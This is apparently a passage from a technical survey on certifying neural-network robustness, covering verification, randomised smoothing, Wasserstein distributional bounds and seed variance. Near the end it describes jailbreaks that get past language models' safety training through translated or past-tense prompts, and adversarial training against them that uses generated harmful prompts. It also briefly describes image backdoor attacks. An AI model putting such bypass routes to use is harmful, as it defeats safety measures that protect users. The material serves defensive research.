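Interval bounds are quick to compute but can be very loose. Suppose two units both carry the same value x, between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and so gives a range from −1 to 1. Training with these bounds favours networks in which such errors stay small. After training, Melis and colleagues use a tighter verifier called α,β-CROWN. If its first bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases.

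Their results are below. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Test set and radius | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
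| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

The true worst-case accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%. AutoAttack and the verifier are both nearly exact for this network, and a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points.

Training a network to be verified makes it less accurate. The teacher for the same radius did better both on unaltered images (73.55%) and under AutoAttack (41.99%). But Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at approximately zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten images were a random sample, the certified accuracy could still be as high as 26%. Even so, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is many times larger for the teacher than for the network trained to be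 verified.

A smaller gap does not mean that a network is more robust. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues tested their method against CC-DIST, an earlier method that also learns from a teacher. Their network had 65.20% certified accuracy and 68.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.80% and 69.97% for the CC-DIST network. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, so either could be the more robust.

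One model is certain to be more robust than another only when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its outputs can change. Their own network retained 36.69% under AutoAttack, so SortNet is more robust on this test. Salman and colleagues obtained a similar result for smoothed networks trained with SmoothAdv. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were higher than the attacked accuracies of the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise alone. Apart from the small chance of false certificates, this shows that SmoothAdv made the networks more robust, not just easier to certify.

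### Loose proofs and weak attacks

For the small MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues, exact results showed how much of the gap came from loose proofs and how much from weak attacks. For larger networks, one can improve the proofs and the attacks separately and see whether certified or attacked accuracy changes. Salman and colleagues tried stronger attacks on the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues. When SmoothAdv estimated each gradient from a single noise draw, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network. With more draws, attacked accuracy fell towards certified accuracy, levelling off at about 128 draws. Part of the original gap was therefore due to weak attacks. The levelling off doesn't prove that the rest is due to loose proofs, since a different kind of attack might lower accuracy further.

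Smoothing certificates can be too small for several reasons, including the ceiling that finite sampling puts on the radius. The standard procedure also doesn't estimate the second most common class's share of the votes, and instead counts every vote not won by the top class as going to a single rival. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 60% of the votes gets a radius of 0.13 under this procedure, but the full formula gives 0.38 if the strongest rival has only 10%. A class that wins 45% against a strongest rival with 20% would have a radius of 0.18 under the full formula, but the standard procedure abstains.

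Even with more sampling, the certified radius may be smaller than the true one, because it must hold for every classifier that would produce the observed votes, and a real network may be far from the worst of them. Cohen and colleagues show that the radius is exact when the base classifier is linear with two classes. Certifying a larger radius for a deep network would need further information about how the network behaves around the image.

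For the teachers of Melis and colleagues, slow proofs are the more likely cause. AutoAttack failed on 72.41% of the CIFAR-10 images with the teacher for 2/255, so the verifier probably timed out on some images for which no adversarial example is known. α,β-CROWN can in principle settle every case given enough time. AutoAttack and the verifier also agree closely on the other networks, which is encouraging, but those networks were trained to behave simply under interval bounds, so an attack that is nearly exact on them could still miss adversarial examples for the teacher.

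When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the interval bounds in training on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the weight became too small. A network with low certified accuracy may therefore be hard to analyse rather than easy to attack.

### Variation between training seeds

Certified accuracy also depends on the random seed used in training, which determines, among other things, a network's initial weights and the order of the training data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a five-minute limit for each.

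At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The standard deviation of the networks' ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment on detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, where the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness, including those of Salman and colleagues and Lai and colleagues. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. On MNIST, the variation between seeds was significantly larger than this. On the Mars images, the variation was not significantly larger than the largest improvement (p = 0.17), but it was just significantly larger than the second-largest, 8.5 points (p = 0.046). Le and Cao conclude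 that many published gains are unconvincing.

The MNIST result may exaggerate how much the seed matters for networks designed to be certified. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and their radii fall in a range where certified robustness drops steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A seed that shifts the whole curve by 0.001 therefore changes the result by about 30 points. Melis and colleagues certified 98.53% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.1, more than ten times as large. Timeouts also count as failures, so some of the variation may come from how hard the networks are to verify. Le and Cao did not test smoothing, but Salman and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 63.8%, with a margin of 0.5 points, for a smoothed CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues. If that margin covers repeated training runs, the seed matters far less for that network.

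Choosing the best seed after verification is not a reliable solution. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, but on the Mars images it was as low as 31.1%. Each half had only 50 images, so chance differences between the images could partly explain the weak correlation.

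Much smaller variation can cast doubt on recent gains. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues report 35.84% certified accuracy, 0.32 points more than the best earlier network of a comparable design. In their controlled comparison, their method reached 35.60% with the same reported settings, cutting the lead to 0.08 points, or eight images in 10,000.

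## Combining added noise with distributional guarantees

Sinha and colleagues' certificate covers a whole Wasserstein ball of distributions but requires a smooth loss. Randomised smoothing works for any network, but it certifies one input at a time. Several methods combine the two to try to get a guarantee that covers whole distributions and applies to ordinary networks.

### A surrogate averaged over noise

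Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, put Gaussian noise z inside the robust surrogate:

φγ(x0) = sup over x of E_z[ loss(x + z) − γ c(x + z, x0) ].

In WRM, the attacker looks for a point with a high penalised loss, whereas here it looks for a point whose noisy copies have a high average penalised loss. A narrow spike in the loss matters less because most of the noisy copies fall outside it.

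Write P ⊕ Z for the distribution that results from drawing an input from P and adding the noise. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is that, for any γ > 0,

sup over P with W(P ⊕ Z, P0) ≤ ρ of E[ loss(x + z) ] ≤ γρ + E_P0[ φγ(x0) ].

Their training algorithm, noisy adversarial learning (NAL), minimises the average surrogate:

1. Start at a training image x0 and draw r noise vectors.
2. Average the gradient of the penalised loss over the r noisy copies and take a step in that direction. Repeat this K times with fresh noise.
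3. Add noise to the altered image and adjust the weights to lower the average loss on the noisy copies.

By default K and r are both 4. The trained model also adds noise to its inputs at prediction.

### How noise smooths a ReLU network

The average loss at x is a weighted average of the loss at all points t, with weights given by a bell curve centred on x. Moving x shifts the bell curve but doesn't change the loss at each t, so the average changes smoothly even if the loss has kinks or jumps. Suppose the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If the bell curve has standard deviation σ = 0.1, the averaged loss is Φ(x/0.1), which has a maximum slope of about 4 and a maximum curvature of about 24.

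Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most 2M/σ² times the distance moved. A large enough γ then gives the penalised loss a single peak, even if the network uses ReLUs.

Noise also fixes the earlier single-ReLU example, where γ = 2 and gradient ascent got stuck at −0.1. With σ = 0.1, the averaged ReLU has a curvature of at most 3.99, just below the penalty's 4, so the objective has only one peak, at about 0.12. The gradient at −0.1 is now 0.16 instead of zero, and ascent crosses the kink to reach that peak.

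In the experiments, keeping the ReLUs improved accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the same CIFAR-10 network, one with ReLUs and one with the smoother exponential linear units (ELUs). Under an attack of ℓ2 radius 1, the ReLU version had 64.66% accuracy and the ELU version had 54.65%.

### Checking the theory against the settings

Yang and colleagues do not make the calculations that follow, which use the settings they report for CIFAR-10.

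With σ = 0.1, the smoothness constant 2M/σ² is 200M. The squared-distance penalty has curvature 2γ, which is 3 at the default γ of 1.5 and 10 at the largest γ tested, 5. Even at the largest γ, a single peak is therefore guaranteed only if the loss never exceeds 0.05. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

A sharper lemma would not close this gap. The best constant that follows from M and σ alone is about 0.48M/σ², a quarter of the published constant. With that constant, the loss could still only go up to 0.21.

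But this condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the averaged loss has a curvature of at most 0.8L/σ, which is 8L here. A γ of 5 is enough whenever L is below 1.25, whether or not the loss has an upper limit. Adversarial training flattens the loss around the data, so many of the searches may well have had only one peak to find. Sinha and colleagues measured the curvature at their training points to check this, but Yang and colleagues do not report doing so.

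The budget raises a separate problem. Because the noise is independent of x and has mean zero, the average squared distance from x0 to x + z is

‖x − x0‖² + dσ²,

where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so the noise alone contributes 30.7. Yang and colleagues define ε² as the average squared distance with the noise included, yet they report ε = 0.92 at γ = 1.5, which makes ε² about 0.85. The same conflict arises on MNIST, where the noise contributes 1.96 and the largest reported ε² is 0.71.

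The most likely explanation is that the reported ε measures only the attacker's deliberate changes, not the added noise. The published update rule supports this. If the penalty included the noise, then with the rule's step size of 0.5/γ and four noise draws, the noise alone would move each altered image about 2.8 from the original, three times the reported ε. The code therefore probably left the noise out of the penalty too. A rescaling in the code could also explain the figures, but neither the paper nor its appendix mentions one.

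Taken literally, the certificate guarantees nothing at ρ = 0.85, because no distribution with this much noise lies in the ball around the training set. Even a transport plan that pairs each noisy image with the closest of the 50,000 training images would reduce the 30.7 by less than 0.3.

The theorem also fails in some cases. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the noise has the same variance, and the attacker moves every input to 0. Adding the noise to these zeros recreates the original distribution, so the distance is zero and any budget allows the attack. If the loss is 1 everywhere, the worst-case average loss is 1. But with ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the surrogate is 1 − 1 = 0 and the stated bound is only 0.5. The proof assumes that the noise stays independent of the original input in every transport plan, and the optimal plan here violates that assumption.

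Both problems disappear if the budget covers only the deliberate moves. Write a for the limit on their average squared length. Applying the duality result of Sinha and colleagues to the averaged loss gives

sup over P with W(P, P0) ≤ a of E[ loss(x + z) ] ≤ γa + E_P0[ sup over x of { E_z[loss(x + z)] − γ‖x − x0‖² } ].

Training does not change, because the noise adds the same amount to the average penalty wherever the attacker moves. With this correction, the value of a can be the reported 0.85, but the bound still requires the true maximum over x.

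Yang and colleagues also prove that the worst loss with noise is never higher than the worst loss without it, and take this as a sign that smoothing makes a classifier more robust. But the comparison uses the same ρ for both, and the defender's noise counts towards it, which leaves less for the attacker. In the earlier example with loss 2z and ρ = 0.25, the attacker could raise the average loss by 1. Noise with variance 0.09 would leave 0.16 for the attacker and reduce the bound on the rise to 0.8. Averaging a linear loss over the noise does not change it, though, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before.

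### Accuracy under attack

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses a ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 radius of 0.92. Stability training, by Li and colleagues, trains a network to make the same prediction for an image and noisy copies of it.

| Training method | Unaltered images | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.90% | 0.88% |
| Noise alone | 88.50% | 22.99% |
| Stability training with noise | 86.50% | 32.51% |
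| SmoothAdv | 80.06% | 48.71% |
| TRADES | 79.53% | 50.43% |
| NAL | 85.44% | 66.93% |

NAL leads TRADES by 16.5 points under attack and is also more accurate on unaltered images. Its lead is 11 points on Tiny ImageNet, and the two are almost level on MNIST.

The figure for PGD training is hard to believe, so this row is weak evidence about adversarial training. Adversarial training at this radius should lower accuracy on unaltered images but preserve much of it under attack, as it did with TRADES. Instead, the PGD-trained network did worse under attack than one trained with noise alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images, 91.90%, is also identical to that of the PGD baseline for a radius of 0.4, which suggests that both results come from the same network.

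NAL's reported accuracy also looks too high. A version trained with γ = 0.25 kept 76.19% accuracy at a radius of 1.53, only four points below its accuracy on unaltered images. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the leading RobustBench networks averaged 75.78% under AutoAttack at a third of that radius. In another of Yang and colleagues' tables, a NAL network with the same design, K and r as the main version has 39.22% accuracy at radius 1, compared with 64.66% for the main version. For that table they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on unaltered images, so the result may depend heavily on when training stops.

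The attack may have been too weak. The paper does not mention averaging the attack's gradients over noise draws, which attacks on randomised models need. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered NAL's accuracy only to 66.73%, but more steps do not help if the gradients are misleading. Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones, which is weak evidence that the direct attack was strong enough.

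Pointwise certificates do not confirm NAL's lead either. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was about the same as that of stability training or slightly lower, even though its accuracy under attack was twice as high. Such certificates could not confirm a lead at radius 0.92, because the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.1 and 100,000 noise draws is about 0.38.

### Learning the penalty instead of fixing it

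WRM and NAL fix γ, so the trainer finds out only afterwards how far the attacker moved the data. Wang, Zhou and Liu, in *DRF* (2024), let the trainer choose the distance and adjust the penalty during training. DRF, short for distributional robustness framework, solves

min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ sup over x′ of { averaged loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖ } ] }.

The penalty λ has the same role as γ. The transport cost is the distance instead of its square, so ε limits the average distance moved.

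The derivative of this objective with respect to λ is ε minus the average distance that the attacker moves the images. After each batch, the algorithm therefore sets

λ_new = λ − ζ(ε − average distance moved),

with a small step size ζ. Suppose ε is 0.5, ζ is 0.02 and the attacker moved the last batch by 0.8 on average. Then λ rises by 0.006, which holds the next attacks a little closer to the originals.

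Wang and colleagues prove that the two sides of the duality formula are equal for a loss averaged over noise, even when some transport costs are infinite. SmoothAdv is then the special case in which moves longer than ε have infinite cost. The theorem covers the average of the loss over the noise, but their algorithm's attack, like SmoothAdv's, raises the loss of the averaged probability.

A plain distance penalty makes the inner search harder to control than a squared one. It grows at the same rate however far the image has moved, so it adds no curvature in the direction of the move, and no value of λ guarantees a single peak. It also creates a peak at the original image whenever the slope of the loss there is below λ. With λ = 1 and a slope of 0.8, for example, moving the image a short way raises the penalty more than the loss, even if the loss is much higher further away.

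DRF can be added to any method that trains a smoothed classifier on attacks. Wang and colleagues tried it with SmoothAdv and with Consistency, a 2020 method by Jeong and Shin that also encourages the network to give similar predictions on different noisy copies of an image. The table gives their MNIST results for σ = 1. Misclassified images count as zero in the average radius, and the other columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

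| Training method | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 1.776 | 95.7% | 93.9% | 80.8% | 43.2% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv with DRF | 1.788 | 95.6% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 44.1% | 13.8% |
| Consistency | 1.818 | 94.2% | 92.0% | 79.0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Consistency with DRF | 1.824 | 94.1% | 92.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% | 20.0% |

DRF raises the average radius by less than 1% in both cases. Almost all of the gain comes at large radii, with a slight loss at small ones. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the average radius rises by no more than 0.005. The table does not show the spread across training runs. Certified accuracy varied enough between seeds in Le and Cao's tests that gains this small are not convincing without repeated runs.

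The starting value of λ mattered more. As Wang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 4, accuracy on unaltered images rose, while certified accuracy at large radii and the average radius fell. The starting value therefore serves as another setting for trading accuracy against robustness, though it should make little difference if training reliably finds the best λ for the chosen ε.

DRF uses the Wasserstein ball only to train the network. To certify the trained network, Wang and colleagues run the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues on each test image and report the pointwise radius. They do not report the distributional bound, which would be λε plus the average surrogate. The certified accuracies therefore assume that the attacker can move each image only up to the same limit.

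### Bounding accuracy when the data shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid both the loss and the search. Their model adds noise to the input once and returns the network's answer, without taking a vote. Its accuracy is the chance that such a single noisy prediction is right, averaged over the data. For Gaussian noise, they prove that

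| accuracy on P − accuracy on P0 | ≤ ψ(ε), where ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

for every distribution P whose average distance from P0 is at most ε. The shift may change the inputs but not the labels.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, ψ(ε) is 0.197. A model with 80% accuracy on the original data therefore keeps at least 60.3% on every distribution in the ball.

The proof compares an image with an altered version at distance r. Adding noise to each gives two overlapping clouds of noisy copies. The network gives a point in the overlap the same output whichever image it came from, so its accuracy on the two clouds can differ only because of the parts that do not overlap. For Gaussian noise, the non-overlapping share of each cloud is exactly ψ(r).

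The next step averages over all the images. The curve ψ flattens as r grows, so the average of ψ over many moves is never more than ψ of the average move. For instance, when σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, an attacker could move half of the images by 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged. The average loss is then at most 19.1 points, compared with at most 19.7 when every image moves by 0.25.

Because the bound uses only the average accuracy, it can be loose for a confident model. Suppose the model correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies of every image. With the same σ and ε, the bound guarantees 79.3% accuracy. Applying the smoothing formula from the previous section to each image shows that the attacker can do no better than move about 15% of the images by 1.65, which leaves accuracy at 86.5% or higher.

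To compute the certificate, Kumar and colleagues measure accuracy on noisy copies of unshifted, labelled data, take a lower confidence bound and subtract ψ(ε). The method works with any kind of network and took about 25 seconds for 100,000 samples. However, CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so 100,000 samples must include repeated images, and the 99.9% confidence strictly applies only to the test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, extending the result to new images from the same source could lower the certified accuracy by up to about two more percentage points.

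### Colour shifts

The distance in this theorem can measure the size of a transformation instead of the difference between pixel values. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the power of θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescale the image so that its brightest value is 1. The size of the shift is the Euclidean length of the vector θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B). Doubling the red and halving the green gives θ = (1, −1, 0), a shift of length 1.41. Measured in pixel values, such a change would be far larger than the radii that smoothing usually certifies.

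Applying two shifts in succession is the same as applying one shift whose θ is the sum of theirs. Gaussian noise in θ therefore works for shifts as pixel noise does for pixel changes, and the same ψ applies. In one experiment, the noise added at prediction had σ = 10, so a shift of length 1.41 could reduce accuracy by at most 5.6 points.

Noise of that size nearly destroys the colours, since it typically makes one channel hundreds of times brighter than the next. Kumar and colleagues go further by replacing the noise with a random choice of channel. They rescale the chosen channel to a maximum of 1 and set the other two to zero. A colour shift only multiplies the chosen channel by a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the network gets the same input with or without the shift. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

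For hue, they rotate all the colours by a random angle, which makes any further rotation irrelevant, and certify an accuracy of 87.9%. For brightness and saturation, they draw the noise uniformly from a range of width a, and accuracy falls by at most ε/a. The expanded version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), finds similar trends on photographs of house numbers.

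These guarantees cover only the exact transformation they are defined for. If a shift changes even one pixel in any other way, the distance becomes infinite and the certificate no longer applies. A photograph taken at dusk has different shadows as well as different colours, so it lies outside every ball of colour shifts around photographs taken at noon. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not capture such changes.

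They also apply the theorem to pixel attacks, where ε is the average ℓ2 length of the changes. As a baseline, they attacked an undefended network and saved the budget for easier images by skipping those that needed the largest changes. They report that the noisy model's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack, so the noisy model is certain to be more robust at those budgets.

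The bound holds in both directions, which makes it useful against poisoned training data. Some people alter the images they publish so that a network trained on them does well on other altered images but badly on ordinary ones. If the alterations have an average length of at most ε, the noisy model's accuracies on altered and ordinary images differ by at most ψ(ε). Someone who has only altered images can therefore hold some out, measure accuracy on them, and get a lower bound on accuracy for ordinary images. In the experiments with σ = 0.4, the two accuracies stayed close even under large alterations, though the noise reduced both substantially.

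### What the three guarantees bound

| Method | What it bounds | What it covers | What a valid result needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAL, with the corrected budget | Average loss on noisy inputs | Every distribution within an average squared distance a of the data | The true maximum of the penalised loss for each image |
| DRF, as reported | Whether the majority vote on one image can change | Changes to that image up to its certified radius | Enough noise draws for each image |
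| Bound of Kumar and colleagues | Accuracy of single noisy predictions | Every distribution within an average distance ε of the data | Labelled samples, and noise suited to the type of shift |

NAL's bound does not cover errors without a further step, and it uses the training or test set in place of P0 without allowing for sampling error. The accuracy bound avoids the difficult search but needs a lot of noise. The average length of the moves is never more than their root mean square, so the accuracy bound also applies to NAL's setting of σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.92. At that setting, it allows accuracy to fall by more than 99.99 percentage points. Limiting the fall to 20 points would require a σ of about 1.8, roughly 18 times the value NAL uses.

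The DRF results allow a comparison between a majority vote and single noisy predictions on the same network, though Wang and colleagues do not make it. For SmoothAdv with DRF at σ = 1, the vote keeps at least 93.7% accuracy on MNIST if an attacker can move each test image by at most 0.25. If 0.25 limits only the average movement, the attacker can concentrate on the images with the smallest certified radii. Applying the knapsack rule to the published radii, in steps of 0.25, then guarantees only 65.0% accuracy.

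The same radii imply that at least 87.2% of single noisy predictions on the unaltered images are right. Subtracting ψ(0.25), which is 10.0 points at σ = 1, leaves at least 77.2% under the average budget. The vote has the weaker guarantee because a small change to an image can overturn a narrow majority and make the vote certain to be wrong, while only slightly reducing the chance that a single noisy prediction is right.

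## Attackers outside the certified set, in images and in text

Most of the certificates so far hold only while the attacker's changes stay within a limit. Real attackers can make larger changes, warp or recolour an image, submit an input unlike anything in the training data, or attack another part of the system.

### Larger changes

A pointwise certificate guarantees the prediction only within its radius. In the earlier smoothing example with a radius of 1.16, an attack of length 1.5 reduces the winning class's guaranteed share of the votes to 25%, so the prediction may change.

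Distributional guarantees weaken more gradually, because the same formula holds for every budget. For the model in the earlier example, Kumar and colleagues' bound guarantees 60.3% accuracy for an average change of 0.25, 41.7% for 0.5, 11.7% for 1 and nothing beyond 1.28. Sinha and colleagues' bound also loosens gradually. A defender who underestimated the attacker still has a guarantee, but needs to know the attacker's real budget to work out how strong it is.

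### Warping and recolouring

Some changes that a person barely notices are very large when measured pixel by pixel. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel sideways turns 20 pixels white and 20 pixels black, a change with an ℓ2 length of √40, or about 6.3. Erasing the stroke turns 40 pixels black, which is also a change of length √40. Any ℓ2 ball around the original image that contains the shifted image therefore also contains a blank one, and a model that gave the same answer throughout the ball would have to classify the blank image as a 1.

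Enlarging the radius is thus a poor way to cover shifts and rotations. Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a norm ball is a threat model and not a complete theory of what looks similar.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection carries over from one kind of attack to another. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. Its accuracy was 91.17% on unaltered images and 69.7% under the attack it was trained for. Accuracy was 44.94% under an attack that recolours the image, 28.41% under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, and 2.08% under an attack that warps the image slightly.

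They then added a penalty on how far the class scores move between an image and an altered copy. The copy can come from an attack or from random noise, and noise takes less computation. The table gives accuracies from a second experiment, which used the same radii.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attacks | 91.08% | 70.02% | 29.38% | 0.79% | 33.69% |
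| with penalty on attacked copies | 89.57% | 70.29% | 34.16% | 17.44% | 51.04% |
| with penalty on uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 27.41% | 26.22% | 60.22% |
| with penalty on Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 32.02% | 16.54% | 58.32% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 85.53% | 59.36% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% |
| with penalty on uniform noise | 78.04% | 60.28% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 70.00% |

Adding noise during training helped considerably against warping and recolouring, although the networks had not been trained on either. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images and under the attack used in training. When Dai and colleagues later fine-tuned networks on a new attack, penalties on random noise often hurt, while penalties on attacked copies usually helped.

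The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The warping and recolouring attacks ran for only 20 steps, and a penalty that flattens the class scores may also make gradients less useful to an attacker. Networks apparently trained in the same way on ℓ2 attacks scored 44.94% under recolouring in the first experiment and 33.69% in the second, so small differences mean little. The ℓ2-trained network withstood all twelve kinds of attack on 0.10% of images, and even the best network in the table did so on only 8.36%.

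Dai and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that limits how much a model's average loss can differ between two attacks. For each attack, the theorem uses the largest change in class scores that the attack can cause on an image, averaged over the images. The difference in loss is at most a constant times the sum of these two averages, plus a sampling error. The penalty lowers the average for the known attack. But bounding the loss under a new attack also requires the average for that attack, which nobody can compute before the attack is known. The theorem therefore helps to explain the gains but does not certify them.

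Knowing the attacks in advance does not solve the problem either. A network trained from scratch on the worst of the four attacks in the table withstood all four on 37.44% of images. These networks had no certificates, but an ℓ2 certificate of the usual size would not have covered the warped images. The certificates for colour shifts described in the previous section cover only colour shifts.

### Inputs of a new kind

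A Wasserstein ball of finite order limits only the average move, so it can cover unusual inputs, but only in tiny proportions. Suppose every input of a new kind is at a squared distance of at least 40 from all the original data. If such inputs make up a share m of a distribution, turning the original data into that distribution requires an average squared distance of at least 40m. If the ball limits this average to ρ = 0.25, m can be at most 0.625%. If 5% of the inputs a system receives are of the new kind, the distribution of all its inputs lies outside the ball and the certificate does not apply.

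Even inside the ball, the certificate guarantees little about the new inputs. If it limits the average loss to 0.1, and the new inputs make up 0.625% of the data, their average loss can be as high as 16, because 0.00625 × 16 = 0.1. At a cross-entropy loss of 16, the model gives the right class a probability of about one in nine million, so it could get every new input wrong without violating the bound.

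In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255, on unusual images. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two would confidently place in different classes. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the images contained object-like shapes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

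The four classifiers agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree and each human choice matches exactly one of them, but the four classifiers' scores could still have differed widely. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier whose predictions reflected people's choices would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would have pulled the others below 50%. The similar scores therefore show that none of the four is much closer to human judgement than the others.

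A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers avoids this constraint, because none of them were used to generate the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between pairs of participants. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. The images were still chosen to make robust networks disagree, so these figures do not estimate error rates on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues also stress that the networks did not fail at what they were trained for. Adversarial training directly guides a network only near the training images, and the generated images were not restricted to that region.

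### Other parts of the system

An attacker who can alter the training data may not need adversarial examples. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a wrong label, so the network learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that adversarial training can make a classifier more robust around each input without detecting a backdoor.

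A pointwise certificate can remain valid for such a network. Turning a three-by-three-pixel square from black to white changes 27 colour values by their full range, an ℓ2 distance of about 5.2, so the image with the pattern is far outside a certified radius of 0.5 around the image without it.

Cullen and colleagues also list model stealing, in which an attacker extracts proprietary information from a model. They recommend treating the model as one part of an organisation's security. A certificate applies only to the component it was computed for. If a car's software first finds road signs in a camera image and then classifies each one, a certificate for the classifier does not cover an attack that makes the first stage miss a sign.

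### Distance between texts

With text, even the basic measure of distance is a problem. One common choice is edit distance, the number of characters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Changing one letter turns "the bridge is now safe" into "the bridge is not safe", which reverses the meaning. "You can cross without danger" means much the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. If edit distance were the transport cost, that cost would be very low for the reversal and high for the paraphrase.

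Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings have ordinary distances between them, and gradient ascent works on them as it does on pixels. But most points between embeddings do not correspond to any text, and two sentences can differ in meaning even when the embeddings of their individual tokens are close.

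The attacker's goal also differs between images and text. An image classifier should keep its answer when the image barely changes, while Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a chatbot should avoid producing harmful content whatever the prompt. An attacker who writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, has no reason to stay close to any particular wording.

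### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training for language models focused on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected the choice of prompts. A model trained this way could resist an elaborate optimised attack but comply when someone translated the request or put it in the past tense. They designed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) to cover more of the prompts that people might naturally write.

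Most language models predict text from left to right, so they are poorly suited to generating a prompt for a given response. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position. Hu and colleagues give such a model a harmful response and use it to generate prompts that could have produced that response. For each type of harmful behaviour, they sample 1,000 prompts, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 that work best, for a total of 1,600.

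The second part of DAT comes from continuous adversarial training, a 2024 method by Xhonneux and colleagues. For each prompt, the attacker looks for a change δ to the embeddings that maximises

log P(harmful response | prompt + δ) − log P(refusal | prompt + δ).

The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower this quantity. A further penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before.

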